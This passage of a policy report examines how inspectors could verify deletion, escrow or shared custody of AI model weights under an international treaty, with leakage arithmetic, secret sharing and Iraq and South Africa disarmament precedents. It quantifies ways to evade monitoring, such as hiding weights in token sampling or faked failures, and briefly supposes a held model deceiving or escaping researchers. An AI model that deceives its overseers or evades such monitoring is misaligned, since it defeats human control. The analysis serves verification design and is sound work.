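That is a strict test for a state trying to hide a large amount of computing, but a weak one for a state trying to smuggle out a model. In their example, 0.1 per cent of a year's traffic is 1,260 TB, enough for more than a thousand copies of a 1 TB model. A single copy is about one part in 1.26 million. If the prover disguised it as ordinary replies to customers, the chance that 3,200 challenges would hit any part of it is

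1 − (1 − 1/1,260,000)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25%.

A 95 per cent chance would require about 3.8 million challenges, each of which involves rerunning some of the data centre's work.

A copy is easier to detect when less data leaves the site. A token needs only about 17 bits, so without the packaging the year's traffic would shrink to around 13 PB. One copy would then be a much larger share of the traffic, and about 40,000 challenges would give a 95 per cent chance of finding part of it. Inspectors should therefore combine the gateway with the tightest limit on outgoing data that the site can work under.

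### Weights hidden in a model's answers

Even traffic that passes every challenge can carry hidden data. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a dishonest operator could steer those choices to spell out a message. Rerunning the model with the same random numbers exposes most of this. But tiny differences in arithmetic between runs force the checkers to tolerate some deviation, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token. For a data centre with 200,000 accelerators, that comes to

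200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

or 5 MB/s, which is enough to leak a terabyte in 2.3 days. The estimate is a worst case, with every accelerator busy and the attacker controlling every answer. If the checkers could reproduce the calculations exactly, the leak would almost disappear. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software, including some from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that makes this possible under fixed conditions.

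The prover could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the points where answers break off. At a normal failure rate, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take millions of years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take about six hours.

Cankaya and colleagues do not try to control data entering the building or specify how the secure facility would rerun the work. They rely on the agreement's rules to limit information that nobody can verify, such as temperature readings from the chips. They also assume that someone else is guarding the building and that the gateways are the only way data can leave.

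### How ready is any of this?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One is network taps, which copy or record the data on a link. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state would have to defeat all of them. The paper deals with the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, but the middle column of the table applies the layers to a copied model.

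| Layer | What it might reveal about a copy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which programs handled the weights | Severe security problems; may need new chips |
| Network taps | Data leaving, or moving between machines | Needs research; some types can be added to existing sites |
| Sensors, such as power meters | When training took place | Needs research; can be added to existing sites |
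| Whistleblower programmes | A copy that an employee knows about | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions about who handled the weights | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | A copy in transit or in use elsewhere | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the chip-based layer, the taps and the sensors until research advances considerably. They also think taps and sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared activity. Deletion is a poor fit because sending one copy of a model is a very small activity.

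Harack and colleagues propose network hardware and enclosures that would record cryptographic fingerprints of all traffic, an approach that Cankaya and colleagues call digital perimeters. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install simple verification devices outside the chips in as little as several months. A complete system would take longer. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. A complete system would also need a neutral data centre for the checks, and the cost and difficulty of installing it at scale are still unknown.

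### Memory cards and hidden cables

A limit on network traffic does not stop people from carrying a copy out on a storage device. A single 1 TB memory card holds as much data as a 1 kB/s link carries in 32 years, so one missed card would undo the benefit of the limit. The verifier's own guards would have to search everyone who leaves, every time. Baker and colleagues describe similar exit checks for a shared data centre where the verifier's staff handle the prover's secrets and the prover's side searches people for storage devices. To protect a deletion claim, the verifier would have to do the searching instead.

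Searches can still deter cheating even if they sometimes fail. If guards find 99 out of every 100 hidden cards, a state that tries once to smuggle out the model has a 99 per cent chance of being caught. Guards would also have to check outgoing equipment, because data centres constantly send out failed drives and servers for repair, and any of them could contain a copy. The simplest rule is that nothing with memory leaves the site until inspectors have destroyed its storage.

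The prover could also build an undeclared link. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the designs of nuclear facilities and visits them during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres and adding tamper-evident cameras. This works best for new buildings, because in an existing one inspectors would have to look for cables behind walls they did not see built.

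Machines can also communicate without a visible cable, for instance by radio, sound, or signals in power lines and cooling pipes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues for limiting such leaks to a few kilobits per second, because stopping them completely would cost far more. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak, and a 1 TB model about 51 years.

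The defences would include metal enclosures, filters on power cables, jamming, and sensors that detect unauthorised signals. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost roughly 0.1 to 0.5 per cent as much as the machines they protect, excluding guards and inspections. These figures come from a three-week survey of published research, and the design still needs a prototype and testing by people who try to defeat it.

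Inspectors would also open some machines without warning to look for undeclared drives and transmitters. As with altered chips, they would probably miss a single modified server. More thorough inspections are expensive because taking apart even ten racks could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars.

### What the date of discovery changes

For a monitored run, these measures can support a credible claim that no copy left. Suppose inspectors install the gateways, search the building and post guards before training starts, and limit outgoing data to 1 kB/s. On day 60 the run breaks an agreed limit, and the parties spend 30 more days negotiating the model's removal. By then at most 7.8 GB has left through the gateways. The inspectors can keep the site closed while they shred every drive and cut the power to the accelerators. The state can then claim that no complete copy left over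 the network, and the verifier can check this against its own records. The claim that nobody carried a copy out is weaker, because it depends on the guards and the searches.

The claim that no copy left is also weaker if the model has served customers. Serving them requires a higher limit on outgoing data, and the state has to persuade others that it did not hide the weights in the model's answers. An agreement could therefore require developers to keep a new model at its training site, with no outside users, until inspectors confirm that the training run was permitted.

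If inspectors discover a training run after it has finished, the gateways will have no record of any copying between the end of the run and their installation. Installing them can only limit further copying from the declared site.

A training run discovered midway falls between these two cases. If inspectors arrive and seal the site on day 60 of a planned 90, the gateways can help show that no later checkpoint left over the network. For the first 60 days, inspectors have to rely on whatever records exist.

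### Reconstructing the days before inspectors arrived

Records held by others are more useful than the prover's own logs, which the prover could have edited. For example, a foreign telecoms company that connects the data centre to the internet might have kept hourly totals of outgoing data. An unexplained terabyte would stand out at a site that only trained models, but could easily go unnoticed at one that also served customers. The 100,000-accelerator data centre that Cankaya and colleagues describe sends out 40 GB of replies every second, so a terabyte is 25 seconds of normal traffic.

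Power records can help show when the run began. If a utility's meters show heavy computing a month before the declared start, the latest checkpoint may contain a finished model rather than one that is two thirds trained. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could disguise training. In their example, training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity, while running a finished model uses 20 per cent. A state could slow its training to match, but the training would then take twice as long. Power records also would not reveal copying, because reading a file for 80 seconds barely changes a data centre's electricity use.

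Stored traffic could reveal copying, but only if someone outside the prover's control received the hashes at the time. Otherwise, the prover could remove the incriminating part of its archive before handing it over. Inspectors would be in a much better position if the site was already under routine monitoring, perhaps to enforce a different rule, because they could discover the banned run on day 60 and still challenge traffic from day 1. Cankaya thinks the prover could keep customer traffic, training data and some checkpoints indefinitely, although privacy law might prevent this in some cases.

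Network taps inside the building would help most. Cankaya estimates that monitoring the network between the AI machines and their storage would cost 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the data centre's cost. The taps could record when machines saved checkpoints and loaded models, and inspectors could match each event to a declared job. The taps would not detect the removal of a drive. But if a machine had read an entire checkpoint on day 45 and no job had followed, inspectors would know which machine to examine and which staff to question.

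## How would escrow or shared custody of weights work?

A state that gives up a model could place the weights in escrow or share custody of them with its rivals instead of destroying them. In escrow, a third party holds the weights and may release them only on agreed conditions. Software suppliers have long deposited source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business. Either side can sue an agent who breaks the rules. No court could reliably force a powerful government to return a stolen model, so an escrow between rival states has to make cheating difficult.

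### Four ways to hold a model

The simplest arrangement is to copy the weights onto a few drives and lock them in a vault that both sides guard. Inspectors have plenty of practice with seals and cameras. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, quotes figures for the International Atomic Energy Agency of more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. But a broken seal shows only that someone has been inside. A thief who takes nuclear material still has to turn it into a weapon, whereas an intruder could copy a 1 TB model in minutes and have it running elsewhere the same day. Drives also wear out, so the custodians would have to move the weights to new ones every few years, and each move would expose the whole model to the technicians.

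Encrypting the copy and dividing the key among the parties solves the maintenance problem. Technicians can check and duplicate the encrypted file without being able to read it, and keep duplicates in several countries in case one vault burns down. The weak point is the machine that reassembles the key, because whoever controls it could save a copy of the key.

A third option is to keep the model in use, but only on hardware that stops working unless the parties keep consenting. Researchers or customers can query the model without seeing its weights.

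States could also deposit the weights with an international body. Its staff might use a vault, divided keys or protected hardware, but the body would decide who gets access. Members would have to trust its officials, each a citizen of some country, and the government of the country where it keeps the weights.

| Arrangement | Who could use the model | Who could leak it | How the parties could lose it | What the host state could seize |
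|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy in a guarded vault | Anyone who gets in | Guards and technicians | Fire or failed drives | The whole model |
| Encrypted copy with divided keys | Any group with enough key shares | That group, or whoever runs the machine that rebuilds the key | Too many holders lose or destroy their shares | Unreadable data |
| Model that runs only under joint control | Approved users, while the parties consent | A host that breaks the hardware, or users who train an imitation on its answers | The hardware wipes its keys by mistake | Machines with the working model inside |
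| Deposit with an international body | Staff, under the body's rules | Staff, or spies among them | Mistakes, or the body's collapse | Whatever the body keeps there, readable or not |

### Splitting a secret among several holders

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of dividing a key. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a curve whose highest power of *x* is *k* − 1. To let any three of five parties recover a secret, a dealer encodes the secret in a parabola and gives each party one point on it.

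The arithmetic works with remainders. Suppose the secret is 10, and everyone agrees to divide each result by 17 and keep only the remainder. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 1, and writes

*f*(*x*) = 10 + 3*x* + *x*².

The secret is the value of the curve at *x* = 0. The five parties receive its values at 1 to 5:

| Party | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3*x* + *x*² | 14 | 20 | 28 | 38 | 50 |
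| Share (remainder after dividing by 17) | 14 | 3 | 11 | 4 | 16 |

If parties 1, 2 and 3 meet, they can work back to *x* = 0. For any parabola, the values at those three points satisfy

*f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3).

With their shares, this gives 42 − 9 + 11 = 44, which leaves a remainder of 10. Any other three parties get the same answer, with different multipliers.

Now suppose only parties 1 and 2 meet. From their values, 14 and 3, they can work out that the secret is 33 plus party 3's share, less any multiples of 17. Party 3's share could be any whole number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different secret. All 17 secrets remain as likely as they were before the two parties met. More computing power cannot help them, because their two shares contain no information about the secret.

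A real system replaces 17 with a prime number more than 256 bits long, and each share is about the size of the key. Encrypting the weights once and dividing the key is more practical than dividing the weights themselves, because each share of the weights would be as large as the model.

In the basic method, the dealer knows the whole secret. Rivals can avoid a dealer by generating the key jointly, as described earlier for master keys. A party might hand in a false share to spoil the result, but later versions let the others check for this.

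### MacAskill's plan for nine countries

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill applies divided control to a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to all nine countries, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

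MacAskill does not name a method, but Shamir's method would work, using a curve whose highest power is *x*⁵. Any six of the nine members could combine their shares to decrypt the weights. Five members combining their shares would learn nothing about the key, so any four could block the other five by refusing to take part.

The main purpose is to restrain the United States, which would host half of the project's data centres and might take full control of them once it had AGI. With divided keys, the United States would need five partners to decrypt the stored weights. Five of the founding members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance, and together they would need only one more partner.

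Any six of the other eight members could also open the weights without the United States. MacAskill's voting rules would not allow this, because the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and releasing weights or deploying a model would need two thirds of the votes as well as the consent of two thirds of the founding members. To make the keys match these rules, the parties could form the key from two random numbers, give one to the United States, and share the other among the remaining eight members so that any five could recover it.

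Six is a compromise between the risk of leaks and the risk of losses. Suppose that, over the life of the agreement, each member has a 10 per cent chance of letting its share leak and a 10 per cent chance of losing it.

| Shares needed, out of nine | Members needed to block | Chance that enough shares leak | Chance that too many shares are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
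| 6 | 4 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1 | One in a billion | 61% |

The percentages are based on the optimistic assumption that the members' failures are independent. Allies help one another, and a hacker who finds a flaw in one member's equipment may be able to use it against the rest.

If each of the nine members held a different ninth of the encrypted file, losing one piece would leave the model incomplete, whatever the key holders agreed. Each member could instead keep the whole encrypted file and a share of the key. Alternatively, an error-correcting code could produce nine pieces, each a sixth of the file's size, and any six members could rebuild the file from theirs. For a model the size of Kimi K3, each piece would be about 233 GB.

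MacAskill proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and says that his specifics are almost certainly wrong. His draft treaty text, in an appendix, leaves out both the encryption and the required consent of two thirds of the founding members, so a major decision would need only two thirds of the votes. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the project but would get no votes. If they bought the full 23 per cent and only the countries' holdings counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent, and could make every major decision alone. The other members would therefore have good reason to insist on restoring the divided keys.

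The plan governs a permitted model whose owners all helped build it and could guard the weights together from the start. In a prohibited run, one state holds everything at the start. If that state later handed over a copy, dividing the key would control that copy but not any copies the state had already made.

### Keeping control while the model runs

Divided keys protect weights in storage, but Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that a model's calculations need full access to its weights. (Cryptographers can calculate with encrypted or divided data, but much more slowly.) The weights of a model in constant use would therefore normally be readable on the machines running it. If six members agreed to run the model in a data centre in the United States, the other members' key shares would no longer protect the weights there.

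Companies face a smaller version of this problem when a customer wants to run a supplier's confidential model on its own machines. OPAQUE has published an open format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes how it works. The supplier provides the conditions for releasing the weights alongside the model, and the customer's machine must pass attestation before the first request. The permission must also stay current as software changes and authorisations expire. Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of measurements from real chips.

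In NVIDIA's guide *Trust & Threat Model*, separate organisations fill three roles. The model's owner sets the release conditions, a key-release authority holds the reference measurements and audits each release, and a platform operator provides the machines' basic software. In an agreement between states, the states could jointly set the conditions and a joint body could release the keys, while the host state ran the machines. If each key expired after a day and renewing it required the consent of six of nine members, any four could shut the model down within a day by refusing.

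But the expiry works only if the machines enforce it. A host that had extracted the weights could load them onto other computers and ignore the joint body. The physical attacks described earlier succeeded against the kind of protected hardware these schemes rely on, so the parties would need something closer to flexHEG's tamper-responsive casings. MacAskill's plan also gives the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches for the data centres. A kill switch could stop a host from using those machines, but it would not affect a copy of the weights on a separate drive.

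Even if the weights stay secret, someone could also train an imitation on the model's answers. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet standard, warns that detailed outputs, internal representations and diagnostic data can be valuable too. Safety researchers often want that internal data, so the custodians would have to decide how much each researcher could take away.

### What MIRI's draft treaty leaves out

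MIRI's draft is the most detailed published text for an agreement that would prohibit some training runs. It would ban training above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring above 10²². Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve a monitored run in person. A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, could then demand checkpoints and the final model. Inspectors would not be allowed to remove data or storage devices from the site, so the state itself would have to hand over the checkpoints and model. Scher and colleagues leave the details to an annex they have not written.

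A state that discovers a training run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the body's approval. The draft has no rule about the weights the run has already produced. If anything, it implies that someone keeps them, because a developer cannot resume training without the latest checkpoint. Unless the body orders otherwise, the state where the run took place would keep them.

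Several other provisions come close.

| Provision in the draft | What it would do | Why it does not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints on request | Gives the body a copy of the model | The state keeps its own copy |
| Destruction certificates | Record the supervised destruction of AI chips | They do not cover weights or storage drives |
| Penalties for a violation | Allow more monitoring, limits on AI activities, surrender of hardware, and sanctions | They could stop a state from running the model, but do not mention removing it |
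| Withdrawal from the agreement | Requires a state to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" | The draft does not define these assets, and its only example is chip-making equipment |

The draft defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A negotiator could argue that the weights of a powerful model are an "ASI-enabling asset". The draft also uses that term to specify when cyber or military operations against a violator must end, so a state under attack might have to guess whether handing over its weights would be enough to end them.

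The gap exists because the draft aims to stop dangerous models from being created. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. According to MIRI's own summary of the draft, software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the agreement mainly controls hardware.

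Controls on hardware do not fully make up for the missing rule. The draft exempts groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, at 141 GB. A state could therefore surrender every larger cluster and keep 16 H200s, which together could hold roughly 2.3 TB, enough to run a model the size of Kimi K3.

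The Coalition Technical Body is not ready to act as a custodian either. The draft says that states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Another article requires the body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, to help them verify compliance. These rules could conflict if a checkpoint were deposited with the body. The Executive Council, which would rule on violations, initially consists of the United States and China and can act only by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself.

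*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft, would suit custody better. It is published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers. Its council has 15 members and decides most matters by majority. The agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it tells all members enough to judge for themselves. But this version has no rule about leftover weights either.

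An article added to the agreement would need to specify which checkpoints, compressed versions and retrained descendants it covers, and whether the state must destroy or deposit them. For deposited copies, it would also need to define who may open them and what happens to them if the agreement ends. To deal with withdrawals, Scher and colleagues suggest moving AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A third country could hold an encrypted model in the same way, provided it did not also hold enough key shares to decrypt it.

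### The case for keeping a sealed copy

One reason to keep a copy is that investigators could use it to test what the model can do and whether the state described it truthfully. If a suspicious model turned up years later, they could also compare its weights with the copy's. Fingerprints miss retrained descendants, but a descendant's weights are usually close to the original's. Investigators might need to keep only one weight in every thousand, which would be useless for running the model but could be enough to recognise a lightly retrained copy. A careful cheat could defeat that comparison by reordering the network's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers.

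Safety researchers might also learn from a model that exceeded the training limits, for example which dangerous abilities appear at that scale. MIRI's draft would not yet let them study one, because it gives the Coalition Technical Body the power to test models from declared runs within the limits but does not mention models that exceed them.

Destruction is also irreversible, even if the accusation turns out to be mistaken or the rules change. Under MIRI's draft, the body's director-general can lower a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A lawful run could therefore break the limit one day and comply again a month later. If inspectors had destroyed the model in the meantime, the state would have needlessly lost months of work.

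A state that would refuse to destroy a model's weights may agree to deposit them, because it gives up the use of the model but keeps some hope of getting it back. Even a deposit is a large concession, though. In the early confidence-building steps that Scher and colleagues suggest, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, but these would exclude weights and algorithms. Domestic law might also be an obstacle. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois law that, from January 2027, will require large developers to protect their weights against theft and unauthorised access. A developer under such a law might want explicit legal permission before giving a copy to foreign inspectors.

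### The case for destroying it

A sealed copy remains a target for as long as it exists. If the chance of theft is 1 per cent a year, the chance over 20 years is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Attempts to steal the weights would probably come from governments. According to the security company Irregular, only the top two of the five levels on RAND's scale for protecting weights aim to withstand highly sophisticated attackers such as nation-states. The custodians would need to maintain that level of security for decades at every site where someone could read the weights.

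The copy is also most valuable when the agreement is failing. If relations collapsed, the host could seize the vault, and members with enough key shares could open the model before their rivals did. Each side would have a reason to move first because it would fear that the other was about to act. Opening a vault takes hours, far less time than repeating a large training run.

Custodians may be tempted to use the models they hold. A council that stored a powerful model as evidence could later vote to use it against an epidemic or a cyberattack, and each exception would make the next one easier. If a model might deceive or escape the people studying it, even research in custody carries some of the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

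The case for destroying the sealed copy is strong if it is likely to be the last one, because destruction would then remove the capability until someone trained another model. It might be the last copy after a monitored training run with tight limits on outgoing data. If the run was discovered late, the state may well have hidden another copy. Destroying the sealed one would still prevent its theft, but it would also deprive other countries of evidence and the chance to study a model they might one day face.

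The parties could combine the two by keeping the copy for a fixed period, say 180 days, while investigators examine it, and then destroying it. Deadlines can slip, as they have for the last official stocks of smallpox virus. To prevent this, the parties could split the key so that every share is needed to open the weights. Any party could then destroy the copy on the agreed date by destroying its share, without anyone's permission. It could also do so early, so the depositing state would have to accept the risk of losing the model before the investigation ended.

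### What a deposit cannot prove

A custodian can check that a deposited file has not changed. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, describes a format that lists the cryptographic fingerprint of every file in a model, including its weights and configuration, and digitally signs the list. If inspectors had recorded the fingerprints at the end of a monitored training run, they could confirm that the custodian held the same model, and repeat the check years later.

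If inspectors discover a training run late, they might have no earlier fingerprint of the weights to compare with the deposit. The state could then deposit a correctly signed checkpoint from day 60 of a 90-day run and claim it was the finished model. Inspectors could compare the deposited model's answers with those of the model the state had been using, but only if they had observed that model in use. Without such a comparison, the deposit proves only that the state had a model, which may not be the one that alarmed its rivals.

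Depositing a genuine copy of the weights is no evidence that a state has given up its other copies. Every copy has the same fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint cannot show how many exist. A state could deposit the same model with nine custodians, pass every check, and still keep a tenth copy.

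## What do earlier cases of ordered destruction and custody show?

No state has yet had to prove that it gave up a trained model. The closest precedents are two states that gave up weapons, laboratories that gave up a virus, and companies that a regulator ordered to delete models. In each case, outsiders had to judge whether anything was left.

### Iraq destroyed weapons with nobody watching

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise the work and gave the nuclear part to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iraq declared some of its stocks in April 1991, secretly destroyed much of the rest that summer, and admitted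 the destruction only in March 1992.

The supervised destruction in Iraq went fairly smoothly. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and over 3,000 tonnes of the ingredients for making them. Inspectors saw these weapons before and after they were destroyed, so they could subtract them from their count of Iraq's arsenal. Iraq's secret destruction of other weapons caused arguments for more than a decade.

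Missiles were the easiest part to reconstruct because Iraq had bought a known number from the Soviet Union. UNSCOM's January 1999 report to the Security Council accounts for them as follows.

| What Iraq said had happened | Missiles |
|---|---|
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 |
| Fired in the 1991 Gulf War | 93 |
| Used in tests and development | 69 |
| Used up before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
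| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision | 48 |
| Destroyed secretly in 1991 | 85 |
| Total bought | 819 |

Inspectors dug up the wreckage of the secretly destroyed missiles and identified engines from 83 of the 85. Two of the 819 missiles were still in doubt more than seven years after the destruction.

The destruction of Iraq's biological weapons was much harder to verify, because no supplier's records showed how much anthrax Iraq had. Iraq denied having made such weapons until July 1995. By then UNSCOM had found that Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of imported growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to a chicken farm where it had stored more than half a million pages of documents. It also declared that it had produced about 8,500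 litres of anthrax and poured all of it away in 1991.

In its new declarations, Iraq said it had filled five missile warheads with anthrax, but laboratories found traces of the bacteria on fragments of at least seven. Iraq then changed its account, which made inspectors trust the rest of it less.

Kamel told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. As far as anyone now knows, he was broadly right, but inspectors could not confirm it. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council that Iraq had offered "no convincing evidence" that it had destroyed its anthrax. He also described an Iraqi air force document suggesting that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, and Blix treated them as unaccounted for until someone showed otherwise.

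In March 2003 Iraq proposed measuring how much anthrax it had poured into the ground. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, replied that the results "would still be open to interpretation" and that inspectors would still need to know how much Iraq had produced. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had already cited the missing anthrax to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. The invasion began less than two weeks after Blix's reply.

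Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than a thousand people, could search anywhere and question anyone it had captured. Its *Comprehensive Report* (2004) concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group thought Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons too, but even with control of the country thirteen years later, it lacked the evidence to document this fully.

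Inspectors had missed several small things. One scientist had kept a collection of bacterial strains at home, including one that could have served as the starting culture for a weapon. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges, buried key components and a stack of drawings in his garden in 1991. They stayed there through two rounds of UN inspections until he led American officials to them in June 2003. C. J. Chivers reported in the *New York Times* in 2014 that US troops had also found roughly 5,000 chemical munitions dating from before 1991. Many were corroded leftovers, and they were not evidence of a revived programme. Iraq's destruction had been real but incomplete, and a single leftover file would be enough to preserve an AI model.

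### South Africa kept the uranium and the paperwork

South Africa also dismantled its nuclear weapons before any inspectors arrived, yet within a few years other governments believed that it had done so. By 1989 it had built six nuclear devices and begun a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in February 1990. Engineers melted down the highly enriched uranium, recast it and returned the last of it to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991. South Africa had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty two months earlier.

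International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors arrived in November 1991 with a list of South Africa's nuclear material. The list included the uranium from the nuclear devices, but the government had not told the inspectors what it had been used for. De Klerk revealed its purpose to parliament only in March 1993. The agency then sent a team that included nuclear weapons specialists. They compared records of the uranium sent to Armscor, the state arms company, with records of what had come back. They also checked the dismantling records, visited the former weapons buildings and interviewed people who had worked there. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill in two shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests.

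South Africa's government offered inspectors access to any place at any time, "within reason". In September 1993, almost two years after the first inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency told its member states that it had found no sign that the country's declared inventory was incomplete. The agency did not reach its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use, until 2010.

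Physics gave the inspectors a check that did not depend on South Africa's honesty. Natural uranium is about 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the type that weapons need. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount of product rich in uranium-235 and a large amount of waste with very little. The plant can neither create nor destroy uranium-235, so

*F x*(F) = *P x*(P) + *W x*(W),

where *F*, *P* and *W* are the masses of natural uranium, product and waste, and each *x* is the fraction of uranium-235 in them. Because *F* = *P* + *W*, the waste for each kilogram of product is

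*W*/*P* = (*x*(P) − *x*(F)) / (*x*(F) − *x*(W)).

For product at 90 per cent and waste at 0.3 per cent, this comes to about 217 kilograms of waste for every kilogram of product. Outside analysts think each South African device contained about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. To hide enough for one more device, South Africa would have had to explain away about 12 tonnes of waste or falsify what it contained. When an early balance did not seem to add up, inspectors examined the plant's daily operating records and concluded that its production was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

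The government also shredded thousands of technical documents before de Klerk's announcement. Wynand Mouton, a South African professor whom de Klerk had appointed as an independent auditor, oversaw the shredding. Inspectors could not rule out that someone had kept a photocopy. They could accept some doubt about the documents because a bomb also needs uranium, which they could weigh. Model weights are more like the documents than the uranium, but a state that has them needs only computers to run them, and millions of suitable chips are in commercial use.

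South Africa was allowed to keep its uranium under international safeguards, an arrangement close to custody. Outside estimates put the amount at around 220 kilograms. The country has guarded this material for far longer than it took to dismantle its nuclear devices. In November 2007, two groups of armed men broke into Pelindaba, where the uranium is stored, and shot an employee in a control room, but they did not reach the uranium.

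### Evidence that a copied file does not leave

The two cases differed mostly in what each state had kept. South Africa could show inspectors the material from its weapons, while Iraq had blown up its weapons or poured them away and had few records of how much. The agency's methods also suit things that people can count and weigh. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the physical inventory listing, in which a facility reports the type, quantity, form and exact location of all its nuclear material. Inspectors check these lists against their own measurements to see whether anything is missing.

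For AI, Krawec suggests a similar inventory of a data centre's hardware, including its chips, memory and storage, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one. Such an inventory would give inspectors a list of devices to wipe but, as the table shows, not a list of the copies of the weights.

| Evidence | What it gave weapons inspectors | What it could give inspectors of weights |
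|---|---|---|
| A known starting total | 819 missiles bought from one supplier | Nothing, because anyone with access can make another copy |
| Wreckage | Engines from 83 of 85 missiles | Shredded drives, which look the same whether or not someone copied them first |
| Residue | Anthrax on warhead fragments | Nothing reliable, because reading a file does not alter it |
| Inputs and waste | Growth medium and depleted uranium | Chip and electricity use, which may reveal training but not copying |
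| Records | Plant logs and uranium transfers | Logs of training, checkpoints and access |
| Staff | People who could explain the records | Researchers, engineers and storage technicians |

Watching the destruction also achieves less with weights than with missiles. Each missile destroyed in front of UNSCOM left Iraq with one fewer, but a state that wipes a server in front of inspectors may still have copies of the weights elsewhere.

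Records and people therefore matter more in an AI case than in a nuclear one, and a state that wants other governments to believe it should keep both available. A government that wiped its data centre in a panic before inspectors arrived would repeat Iraq's mistake. It would lose the access logs, the drives' counters and perhaps the only evidence of how many checkpoints had existed. It would do better to switch off the machines, seal the building and invite inspectors to watch the deletion. Inspectors could then check the surviving evidence against records held by others.

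Staff are useful to inspectors only if they can talk freely. South Africa's government wanted the world to know the programme was over, so it told its engineers to explain what they had done. Iraqi scientists had good reason to fear their government, and in early 2003 many refused to meet UN inspectors without an official or a tape recorder present. An agreement on AI could require the state to release its staff from their secrecy obligations in writing and to let them travel abroad with their families for private interviews. This would not guarantee the truth. When Kamel told inspectors in his interview that the weapons were gone, Iraq's declarations were still changing, so they had little reason to believe him.

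### The smallpox virus nobody remembered

A laboratory can grow more smallpox virus from a single vial, so the number of vials a country holds is a poor measure of how much virus it could have. In this respect, model weights are more like the virus than like uranium.

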